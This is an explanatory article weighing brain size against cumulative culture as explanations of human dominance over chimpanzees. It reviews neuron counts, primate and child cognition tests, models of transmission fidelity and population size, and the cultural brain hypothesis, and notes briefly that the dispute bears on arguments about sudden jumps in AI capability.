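# Cumulative culture or larger brains: rival explanations of human dominance and their use in arguments about AI

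## The human–chimpanzee gap and the case for larger brains

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Since then, the human brain has roughly tripled in size. Humans now number more than eight billion and, as ASU News (2019) noted in *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?*, occupy a wider range of habitats than any other species. Chimpanzees survive in parts of equatorial Africa, and their numbers depend largely on what humans do there. Six million years is short by evolutionary standards, and the two species are still close relatives, so such a large difference needs explaining.

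The usual explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is that larger brains made humans more intelligent. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello attribute more of the gap to knowledge that people learn from one another and add to over generations. The dispute matters for AI because some people expect AI capabilities to jump suddenly, on the ground that a small change to an ape brain produced human capabilities. This discontinuity argument is weaker if the change to the brain explains less of the gap.

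### What "smarter" can mean

"Humans are smarter than chimpanzees" combines at least three claims. The first is about how well an individual can solve a new problem without help. The second is about what an adult can do after absorbing the skills of the surrounding society. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that in most times and places, people's exact arithmetic has stopped at "one", "two" and "many", with rough estimates beyond that. A ten-year-old who can do long division is far better at arithmetic than those adults, but doesn't necessarily have a better brain. The third claim is about what a whole population can do. Nobody could invent a smartphone alone, as Derex observes in *Cumulative Culture* (2026), but populations make millions of them.

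Brain size is a trait of individuals, but dominating the planet is something populations do, so anyone who explains dominance by brain size must also explain how better individual thinking leads to more capable adults and more powerful populations. The better versions of the theory include such an explanation.

*Social learning* means acquiring knowledge or skill from others by watching, imitating or being taught by them, as when a child learns to tie shoelaces from a parent. *Asocial learning* means acquiring it alone, by trial and error or by reasoning, as when someone jiggles a key in different ways until the lock opens. *Cumulative culture* is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone in a lifetime. Breadmaking is an example, since it depends on domesticated wheat, milling, yeast and ovens. *Transmission fidelity* is how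 much of a skill or body of knowledge is preserved when it passes from one individual to another. A soup recipe that loses an ingredient each time someone repeats it is transmitted with low fidelity.

### Counting neurons

The general intelligence hypothesis holds that larger brains made humans better than other apes at all kinds of thinking. Comparing brains is the obvious way to look for support. The whole-brain figures in this table come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, the cortical figures for apes and elephants from *The elephant brain in numbers*, and the human cortical figure from *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The ape numbers are estimates.

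| Species | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cerebral cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 8 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| African elephant | 251 | 5.6 |

The elephant shows why the total neuron count is a poor guide. Nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. In the cortex, the main region for planning and reasoning, humans have more neurons than either elephants or chimpanzees, but only about twice as many as chimpanzees, compared with three times as many in the whole brain.

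Apart from its number of neurons, the human brain looks much like that of any other primate. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of cortical neurons to neurons elsewhere. The cortex has the same layers as in other great apes, with the same mix of cell types within them, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has suggested that human cognitive superiority might simply reflect the number of neurons, a proposal that *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites with approval. The idea is attractive because it would have required evolution only to enlarge an existing organ.

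The cortical neuron counts are less certain than they look, though. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that found averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion neurons in the human cortex. If the lowest is right, humans have only about a quarter more cortical neurons than chimpanzees are estimated to have. In all three studies, some people had at least twice as many as others, a spread about as wide as the usual gap between the species. Some of that variation may be counting error, but if much of it is real, ability can't depend on the number of neurons in any simple way.

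A more basic problem is that humans and chimpanzees provide only one comparison, and the two species differ in many ways besides their brains.

### Do good social learners also solve problems well?

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared many more species. They counted reports of social learning, innovation, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as nuts in shells) in over 4,000 articles published over 75 years, and took counts of tactical deception from an existing compilation. The data covered 62 nonhuman species, and they corrected the counts for how much researchers had studied each one. They then ran a principal components analysis, which looks for one underlying score that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in several measures.

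A single score accounted for over 65% of the variation in the five measures, all of which rose with it. Species with more reports of social learning also tended to have more reports of innovation (a correlation of 0.55) and of tool use (0.69). So primate species that are good at learning from others also seem to be individually clever, rather than having one ability in place of the other.

Primatologists may notice clever behaviour in chimpanzees and overlook it in lemurs, but Reader and colleagues got equivalent results when they reran the analysis without the great apes. Allowing for the resemblance between related species cut the share of variation that the main score explained to 53% but did not remove the pattern. The score accounted for 36% of the variation in how well species did in laboratory tests, and it rose with three of four measures of brain size, including the simple ratio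 of the neocortex to the rest of the brain. The fourth measure, how far a species' neocortex departs from the size expected given the rest of its brain, showed no significant relationship with the score, but Reader and colleagues regard that measure as unsatisfactory. The tool-use data also deserve some caution, because three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) supplied 96% of the recorded cases in an earlier version of this kind of dataset, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*.

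If the result holds, it is evidence that general ability exists across primates and goes with bigger brains, which the general intelligence hypothesis badly needs. It doesn't show what caused what. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. They tested both in zoos, where living conditions were similar, and the Sumatrans solved problems better. Forss and colleagues think that selection for learning from others may have improved learning alone as a by-product. If so, brain size and general ability would be correlated even if selection had favoured social learning. Reader and colleagues say that their findings, which concern other primates, leave open whether humans evolved special adaptations for culture.

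### The cognitive niche

Pinker argues that the extra intelligence served to overcome the defences of other organisms. He calls this way of living the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, and those organisms evolve defences. Prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, all at the pace of natural selection. An animal that can reason about cause and effect can think up a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within its own lifetime, while the organisms it eats can respond only by evolving.

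Pinker's main illustration is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its mouth. They smoke it with crusty material from old termite nests, which burns slowly, and seal any other exits where they see smoke escaping. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, when several holes had turned up nothing, one man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

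This example supports both sides. The vine looks like something a clever person thought of on the day, while the insects and the termite nests look like things boys learn from older hunters. Pinker acknowledges that some of the reasoning came down from earlier generations.

Reasoning is only part of the theory. Pinker argues that it evolved together with language and with cooperation between people who are not relatives, and that each made the other two more valuable:

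- Language lets one person have the benefit of another's discovery without repeating the trial and error behind it, which makes discoveries worth more.
- Know-how is cheap to give away, since the teacher still has it afterwards. That makes it an ideal thing to trade for favours, and so it rewards cooperation.
- Cooperation in turn makes language worth having, because there is no advantage in giving useful information to enemies.

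Large brains burn a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so they evolve only when the benefits of intelligence outweigh these drawbacks. Pinker suggests that human ancestors gained more from intelligence than other animals because they had an unusual set of traits: grasping hands freed by upright walking, a diet that included meat, and life in groups. He also cites data from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan on men in hunter-gatherer societies, who do not produce as many calories as they eat until they are 18 and reach their peak at 32. Getting food takes that long to master because the skill is mostly knowledge.

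Pinker therefore considers it "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind. That seems stronger than his argument allows, because passing knowledge on through language is an essential part of the feedback loop he proposes, and it is hard to say how far reasoning would have got without it. His real disagreement with the cultural theorists is narrower. It concerns whether people find good techniques mostly by working out why something will succeed or mostly by copying whatever succeeded last time.

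### Technical reasoning

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues think that people mostly work it out. They call the ability involved *technical reasoning*: an implicit, largely wordless grasp of how physical things act on one another. In *Shaping the physical world to our ends* (2025) they distinguish it from fluid reasoning, the ability to find patterns in unfamiliar material that puzzle-based intelligence tests measure, which requires no knowledge of the physical world. On their account an apprentice who watches a toolmaker does not simply record the movements. The apprentice reconstructs why the steps work, and this is a large part of what keeps a technique intact as it passes from person to person. (This supports an explanation based on individual minds, but it is an awkward fit with the general intelligence hypothesis, because technical reasoning is a fairly specific ability.)

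Much of the evidence comes from experiments with a wheel that has a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. Participants move the weights to make the wheel roll down a ramp as fast as possible, then pass their results to the next person in a chain. Maxime Derex's team used 14 chains of five people, as ASU News reported, and found that the wheels got faster but participants' understanding of them didn't improve. Osiurak's group rebuilt the wheel and wrote new 24-question tests of understanding, but they report in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that understanding rose along with speed.

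Neither result settles much, because seeing a better wheel could itself improve people's understanding. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex addressed this problem by controlling what there was to understand about the task. They put 900 people into chains of five across two experiments. Some adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four abstract sliders that followed the same hidden physics. A third group had sliders whose 20,736 possible settings carried randomly assigned payoffs, so the best anyone could do was try settings and keep those that did well.

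Payoffs rose down the chains in all three conditions, including the random one, so copying and luck are enough to produce some improvement. Understanding also helped. In the first experiment, people with abstract sliders earned about 11 pence more per trial, out of a possible 40, when the sliders followed the physics than when the payoffs were random. Part of this lead was accidental, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels always roll. The second experiment removed this advantage, and the lead shrank to 3.9 pence. The random chains in that experiment gained about one penny per generation, so a structure that people could reason about raised payoffs by roughly as much as the four handovers in a chain.

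The result counts especially against technical reasoning. In both experiments, people who knew they were working with a wheel and could watch it did no better than people with abstract sliders. Saral and colleagues caution that their task involved tuning an existing device, and that inventing a new one may demand more.

Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested something closer to invention. They gave 1,243 people about ten minutes to discover new items by combining ones they already had. Everyone started with six items and could find up to 178 more. One version showed pictures of familiar things, such as a stone or a branch, while the other showed abstract symbols but kept the same working combinations. In each version, some people worked alone (421 in total) and the rest (822) worked in groups of six, whose members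 could look at one another's discoveries.

Groups with familiar pictures found about 1.7 times as many different items as groups with symbols (a regression estimate). Neither groups nor individuals working with symbols did better than bots that combined items at random. Yaman and colleagues attribute the difference to *semantic knowledge* (knowledge of what things are like and what they are for), which they distinguish from technical reasoning. In their computer simulations, populations with both semantic knowledge and social learning built up about twice as many items as populations with social learning alone.

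That counts in favour of the individual mind, since a population of pure copiers stalls. Yaman and colleagues also conclude that the efficiency of human innovation does not come mainly from general intelligence, but the experiment is less convincing on this point. Arbitrary symbols give a reasoner very little to work with at the start, so a much cleverer participant might have been stuck too. When Saral and colleagues gave people abstract sliders with a real structure behind them, people found that structure. The symbols do show how much of the apparent ingenuity in the familiar version was knowledge about stones and branches that participants brought with them, much of it learned from other people.

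## The case for cumulative culture

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no human is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat, though they accept that humans may be smarter than other animals. People manage it because they inherit tools, local knowledge and social arrangements that took generations to build.

Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, are blunter. Humans "are not very bright", they write, and intelligence is not what made the species successful. They ask readers to imagine parachuting into the Ituri Forest in central Africa with 19 friends and no equipment, in competition with 20 capuchin monkeys from Costa Rica. After six months, they suspect, more of the monkeys would be alive. (The bet is slightly rigged, since the monkeys would only be exchanging one tropical forest for another.)

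### A second system of inheritance

The theory grew out of a course on human ecology that Richerson, an ecologist, agreed to co-teach when he joined the University of California, Davis, in 1971. According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, he found that hardly anyone had explained how cultural adaptations come about. He and Boyd came to treat culture as a second system of inheritance that works alongside genes, an approach researchers call dual inheritance theory.

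Evolution by selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass their traits on, and that some traits spread more than others. Culture meets all three requirements. Chudek and colleagues give the example of a young hunter who wants to know how long to make his arrows. He takes the average length of the arrows used by the three most successful hunters around him. If everyone does this and there is a best length, arrows will converge on it under many conditions, even though nobody has thought about aerodynamics.

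Watching other people is a waste of time when trial and error is easy. Social learning also works best when the environment changes at a moderate rate. If the environment hardly changes, genes can encode the right behaviour directly, and if it changes completely in every generation, the parents' methods are out of date. Chudek and colleagues point out that the climate fluctuated more and more over the past five million years, which would have favoured social learning. But other species lived through the same climate, and they largely leave open why only humans came to depend so heavily on culture.

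Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn forwards but can't slip back. Someone improves a tool, other people copy the improved version faithfully, and the next improvement starts from there. Chimpanzees may also find better methods, but he thinks other chimpanzees don't copy these methods closely enough to preserve them.

Henrich adds the idea of a *collective brain*, a population whose members innovate by sharing and recombining knowledge. He illustrates it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with two imaginary populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. Each Genius has a 10% chance of coming up with a certain invention in a lifetime, and each Butterfly has a 0.1% chance. A Genius has one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time.

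In the long run, only about 18% of Geniuses have the invention. (If x is the share who have it, then x = 0.1 + 0.9 × x/2, which gives x = 0.18.) Nearly all Butterflies have it. Once it is common, a Butterfly lacks it only if ten separate attempts to learn it all fail, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

The example assumes that both populations copy equally well. Osiurak's group would object, because their technical reasoning account holds that people copy a technique partly by working out why it works. If so, geniuses should also be better at copying.

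### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose a skill passes down a chain of people, and each copy succeeds with probability p. On average, the first failure comes at copy 1/(1 − p), which is the tenth copy if p is 90%, the twentieth at 95%, and the hundredth at 99%. Halving the error rate doubles the average number of copies until the first failure, so a small gain in fidelity matters more when copying is already good.

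Fidelity also limits how complicated a skill can become. If a technique has ten steps and learners get each one right 99% of the time, they copy the whole technique correctly about 90% of the time, and it lasts about ten copies. They copy a 20-step technique correctly 82% of the time, and it lasts between five and six copies. To make the longer technique last for ten copies, learners would have to halve their error rate on each step.

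Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, modelled how culture accumulates, with invention included. Transmission fidelity had the largest effect on how much culture built up. Combining existing traits helped more than modifying them, and inventing entirely new ones seemed unimportant.

Laboratory experiments are broadly consistent with this view. Researchers have asked chains of people to make paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* lists studies in which improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk. But people can copy faithfully without imitating someone's movements. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, children reproduced an improved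 design without seeing how anyone had made it.

### Explorers, cassava and the wait for farming

Henrich's best-known evidence concerns Europeans who starved where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led a large, well-equipped expedition to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped it for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that the Central Inuit had already lived in the region for centuries. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian outback because, according to Chudek and colleagues, they didn't know how Aboriginal people removed the poison from local plants. In 1822 Alexander Pearce and seven other convicts escaped into the Tasmanian forest with a steel axe. Over three months they fed themselves only by stealing from Aboriginal foragers and eating one another.

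*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* calls accounts of failed explorers "compelling motivational narratives", which seems about right. They give a reason to look for a theory, but they are a weak test of one. People chose them because the explorers failed, and 129 men in one place are harder to feed than a few families who move around. The stories make it very hard to believe that a clever adult can work out in a few months how to live by foraging. But they don't show that intelligence was unimportant, because the foragers who built up the knowledge also had human brains, and a chimpanzee raised by an Inuit family would not learn to hunt seals.

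Cassava is a better example because a cook's own reasoning would be misleading. Bitter cassava contains cyanide. Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, so a cook who experimented would probably conclude that the other steps were pointless. The harm from skipping them would appear only years later. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, point out that cyanide does serious long-term damage in amounts too small to taste, and say that people have to keep up some useful practices in spite of their own intelligence. After the Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the processing methods, chronic cyanide poisoning became a problem there and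 remains one.

This shows that a tradition can contain more than its practitioners understand. Saral and colleagues found the same thing on a small scale when payoffs rose even along the chains with random payoffs. It is harder to say how much of a forager's knowledge is like cassava processing and how much is like the Yanomamö hunter's knotted vine.

Henrich's side also points out that human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If large brains were enough, it is hard to explain why farming took so long. But people were learning from one another throughout that time, so the cultural view has to explain the delay too. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* gives one explanation, which is that the climate became stable enough for accumulated knowledge to stay useful. Farming began independently in several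 parts of the world within a few thousand years, which suggests an outside cause. If that cause was climate, the delay is little evidence for either view. Foragers had in any case reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich concede in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than the things some animals make without cultural learning. They think the advantage of culture was speed, since it produces well-adapted tools much faster than genetic evolution can.

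### Tasmania

In a real population, many people learn the same skill. If one apprentice fails, another may succeed, so a skill should be safer where more people practise it. Henrich used this idea in 2004 to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were only a few thousand Tasmanians, and their toolkit was among the simplest ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both disappeared from the archaeological record a few thousand years ago.

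In Henrich's model, all N members of a population try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies vary, however, and the larger the spread β, the more often a lucky learner surpasses the model. In each generation, average skill changes by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The logarithm is there because the best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few. Skill improves only when N is above a threshold. The threshold is about 1,700 people if α is eight times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. Harder skills therefore need larger populations, and a population that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours should lose its hardest skills first.

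Critics have objected more to how the model is applied than to its mathematics. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that foragers' toolkits reflect how risky their food supply is, and that simple tools were adequate in Tasmania. Some tools that Tasmanians lacked may have appeared on the mainland only after rising seas had cut Tasmania off, in which case Tasmanians never lost them. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that everyone in the model can copy the best expert in the population, whereas children in many societies learn mostly from their parents.

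Comparisons between societies have produced mixed results. Michelle Kline and Boyd studied ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Several comparisons of hunter-gatherers found that environment predicted toolkits better than population size did. In some laboratory experiments, larger or partly connected groups accumulated more. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that the standard evidence for growing complexity shows only that discoveries have become more numerous and that new inventions build on old ones. Neither fact means that the artefacts themselves became more complex.

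The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, whom Henrich also discusses, are a clearer case than Tasmania. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows. They relearned these skills when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived about 40 years later, which suggests they had not simply stopped needing the tools. The case shows that small groups can lose valuable knowledge, but not that population size explains most differences in technology.

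### Testing children against apes

Tomasello's group proposes the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from apes mainly in early-emerging skills for learning from and communicating with others. Children then use these skills to learn everything else. If this is right, at some age children should be no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already much better at social tasks. The general intelligence hypothesis predicts that children will be equally far ahead on both.

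Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years from starting school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, such as following a reward under moving cups, choosing the larger quantity, or finding food by following an experimenter's pointing. The figures show the percentage of correct responses.

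| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

("Theory of mind" here means following someone's gaze and recognising what they are trying to do.)

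The totals fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis almost perfectly, but they depend heavily on two small tests. One was a single trial in which participants had to use a stick to reach a reward, and 74% of chimpanzees succeeded compared with 23% of children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, and without the stick trial they would lead the chimpanzees by about five points across the physical tasks. The other was a three-trial test of social learning. Leaving it out would shrink the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tasks from 38 points to 20, which is still large, so the social difference looks more robust than the tie on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues mention another reading of the causality results, that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

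The experimenters were human, which may have handicapped the apes. The children watched a member of their own species, with a parent in the room, while the apes watched a member of another species through mesh or plexiglass. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant effect of human partners, and that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects. They also note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones. They consider this relevant because humans bred dogs to live with people, but it could equally mean that the social tasks measure how well an animal is attuned to humans.

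The children's age is also a difficulty. Testing toddlers excludes the effects of schooling, but human brains mature slowly, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. An advantage in general reasoning might appear only later in childhood, when it would be very difficult to separate from what children had learned.

The most damaging result came when Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012) gave the same tests to 13 macaques and five baboons. Monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, but they did about as well on quantities, social learning and communication. Chimpanzees did better on causality only because no monkey used a stick as a tool, and the macaques beat the chimpanzees on theory of mind. Pika, Sima and colleagues (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, 2020) found that a small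 group of hand-raised ravens matched apes on most of an adapted version of the tests.

Reader and colleagues found that general ability rises with several measures of brain size across primates, which is evidence against the view that brain size makes little difference to these abilities. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the tests may instead miss differences between species. The tests came largely from research on human child development, and some are so hard that every nonhuman species fails. If the tests can't distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weak evidence that the two reason equally well about objects.

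Tomasello's and Henrich's accounts also differ on timing. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills had probably not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. Chudek and colleagues believe that human ancestors already relied on social learning at least 1.8 million years ago, because their stone tools are so hard to make that modern adults can't match an expert's work even with a finished example and unlimited time.

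### Can other animals learn what they can't invent?

Some researchers think apes don't copy know-how at all. On their view, an ape may notice where others are feeding or what they are using, but it works out the technique for itself, so ape traditions never go beyond what an individual could invent. They call the set of techniques an individual could invent its *zone of latent solutions*.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box of peanuts that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around each box, none of them managed it. (Each group did once break the lid off.) The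 researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the trick, all of them after seeing at least nine successes.

One chimpanzee, Rachel, solved the task after seeing nine successes, while another, Renate, saw 406 and never solved it. Still, the order in which the chimpanzees learned followed who had watched whom, as one would expect if they were learning from each other. Thieves took many of the recordings from the three months before training, so the evidence that the chimpanzees failed to solve the task during that time depends partly on the researchers' own observations.

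*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* describes another experiment, in which four chimpanzees failed to learn stone-tool making from human demonstrations. The sample was small and the task was different, but the contrast again raises the worry about human experimenters in Herrmann's study. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate themselves*, Van Leeuwen warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study and says that humans are much more inclined than chimpanzees to learn from others.

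Bumblebees gave a similar result. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. No untrained bee opened it, even in a colony that had access for three hours a day over 24 days. Training a demonstrator took about two days and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. But five of the 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step.

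So the ability to learn from others what one could not invent alone is not uniquely human and does not require a large brain. In both experiments, though, humans supplied the invention, and neither the chimpanzees nor the bees went on to build one improvement on another. Homing pigeons come closer to doing that. Pairs found more efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer, although a single pigeon could in theory have found the final route. Such improvement may require very little thought, since the simulated birds in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* improved their routes without sophisticated reasoning or communication.

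### Open-endedness

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from results like these that neither accumulation nor high fidelity distinguishes human culture. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence offspring without changing their genes. Each new leafcutter ant queen, for instance, carries a mouthful of fungus from her mother's colony to start her own, and over millions of years the fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. The ants pass the fungus on faithfully and it accumulates changes, but this process produces only fungus. Human culture is *open-ended*, meaning it can keep producing new kinds of things without reaching a limit. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already linked what makes human culture distinctive to this property.

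Morgan thinks the reason lies in how people plan. His example in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) is making breakfast for his sons. He has to get out the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each of these subgoals has its own steps that must be done in the right order. If animals can't hold long nested sequences like this in mind, their traditions will stop developing however faithfully they copy.

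This weakens the case that transmission fidelity explains human dominance, and it gives the individual mind a bigger role. A capacity for nested planning is a feature of individual brains and would be useful to someone working alone. But this explanation is still a hypothesis, and being able to imagine endless sequences doesn't guarantee that a society will keep finding useful ones.

Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, model cultural evolution at the level of whole societies. They represent a society's culture as a string of 0s and 1s and its problems and goals as another string. The culture is effective to the extent that the strings match. If the culture is 1000 and the problems are 1010, changing one of the four digits would make them identical, so effectiveness is 75%. Longer strings represent greater complexity. A society gains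 resources by matching its problems well, and gains more when the problems are complex. It uses these resources to change both strings.

Most simulated societies ran out of resources and stopped changing. Open-ended growth was extremely rare and happened only when culture and problems shaped each other, with enough randomness to keep disturbing the match between them and enough selection to restore it. The model's strings of digits leave out nearly everything about real people, including how they learn. But the model offers a reason why a species could have capable brains and faithful copying for a very long time before its technology began to advance rapidly, which is that it also needed a steady supply of new problems worth solving.

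## The cultural brain hypothesis

The *cultural brain hypothesis* holds that selection favoured brains that could store and manage knowledge, whether their owners learned it alone or from others. This could explain why people need brains three times the size of a chimpanzee's even if they get most of their know-how from others. A small brain may be enough to copy one trick, as bumblebees can copy a trick they could not invent, but an animal that copies thousands needs the capacity to store them.

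Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich (2018) turned this idea into equations and a computer simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. Their hypothesis applies to any animal that learns, whereas Tomasello's cultural intelligence hypothesis concerns the skills that separate human toddlers from apes.

The model rests on three assumptions. A large brain takes a lot of resources to grow and run. It can also hold more useful knowledge, such as where to find water or how to deceive a rival. Useful knowledge helps an animal survive and have more offspring.

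### The simulated life cycle

The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 animals. They all have tiny brains, know nothing and learn only by themselves. Each generation then goes through five steps:

1. Each newborn has a single parent. It inherits, with occasional mutations, its brain size, its tendency to copy others, its willingness to copy adults other than its parent, and its skill at picking knowledgeable ones.
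2. It either copies its parent or learns alone.
3. It may then learn alone again or copy another adult in the group, and it keeps the result only if that beats what it already knew. An animal that wants to copy but won't copy anyone except its parent learns nothing at this step.
4. It has a one in ten chance of moving to another group.
5. It dies or survives to breed, depending on its brain size and its knowledge.

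In the model, an animal that learns alone acquires, on average, knowledge equal to a fixed fraction of its brain size. An animal that copies another acquires, on average, a fixed fraction of what the other knows, and this fraction represents transmission fidelity. Results vary around these averages, so a lucky copier can surpass the animal it copied, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania, but no animal can know more than its brain can hold.

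Muthukrishna and colleagues ran this simulation for 200,000 generations, which, at human generation lengths, is roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. They repeated it under many settings and treated the outcome of each run as a species.

### The price of a large brain

Muthukrishna and colleagues set an animal's chance of dying before it can breed at:

(b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

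Here b is brain size, a is knowledge, and λ is the extent to which knowledge helps an animal survive in its environment. The ratio a/b is the share of the brain filled with knowledge.

An animal with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 2, the highest value in the simulations, filling half the brain with knowledge cuts the risk to 9.2%, and filling all of it cuts the risk to 3.4%, about the same as for an empty brain of size 18. Knowledge can therefore offset most of the risk of having a large brain.

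A large brain is no safer than a small one that is equally full. A full brain of size 25 carries a risk of only 0.8%. In the model, the benefit of a larger brain must come through births instead. Knowledgeable animals usually have more offspring than their neighbours, and groups that know more can support more members. A group's capacity is 10 plus ten times its members' average knowledge, so a group with an average of 5 has room for 60.

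The model greatly simplifies the brain by representing its size, complexity and organisation with a single number. It therefore doesn't distinguish a bigger brain from a better organised one, and much of the dispute between the general and cultural intelligence hypotheses is about that difference. In tests by Forss and colleagues, for example, Sumatran orangutans outperformed Bornean ones even though their brains are broadly similar in size.

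### Why cumulative culture is rare

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying, even though it saves effort, need not benefit a species that adopts it.

Suppose learning alone brings in food worth 10 but takes effort worth 2, for a net gain of 8. Copying takes no effort, but the environment sometimes changes, so copied information may be out of date. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who learned for themselves, whose information is current, so they gain almost 10 and become more common. As they spread, they copy each other more often, and their information becomes more outdated. They stop spreading when their gain falls to 8, which is what everyone gained before copying existed. Copying can therefore spread through a population and leave it no better off, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*.

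The simulated animals escape the paradox because they choose whom to copy. Young animals that seek out knowledgeable adults preserve the copying errors that happen to be improvements and pass them on. Copiers therefore add to the stock of knowledge as well as drawing on it. But the simulated environment never changes, so knowledge never goes out of date, which makes the paradox easier to escape than it would be in nature.

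Boyd and Richerson described another obstacle in 1996. An ability to copy complicated skills is useful only if others have such skills, and they will have them only if the ability is already common. The first animals born with it have its disadvantages but get little benefit. Boyd and Richerson call this a *fitness valley*, because a species would have to become worse off before becoming better off.

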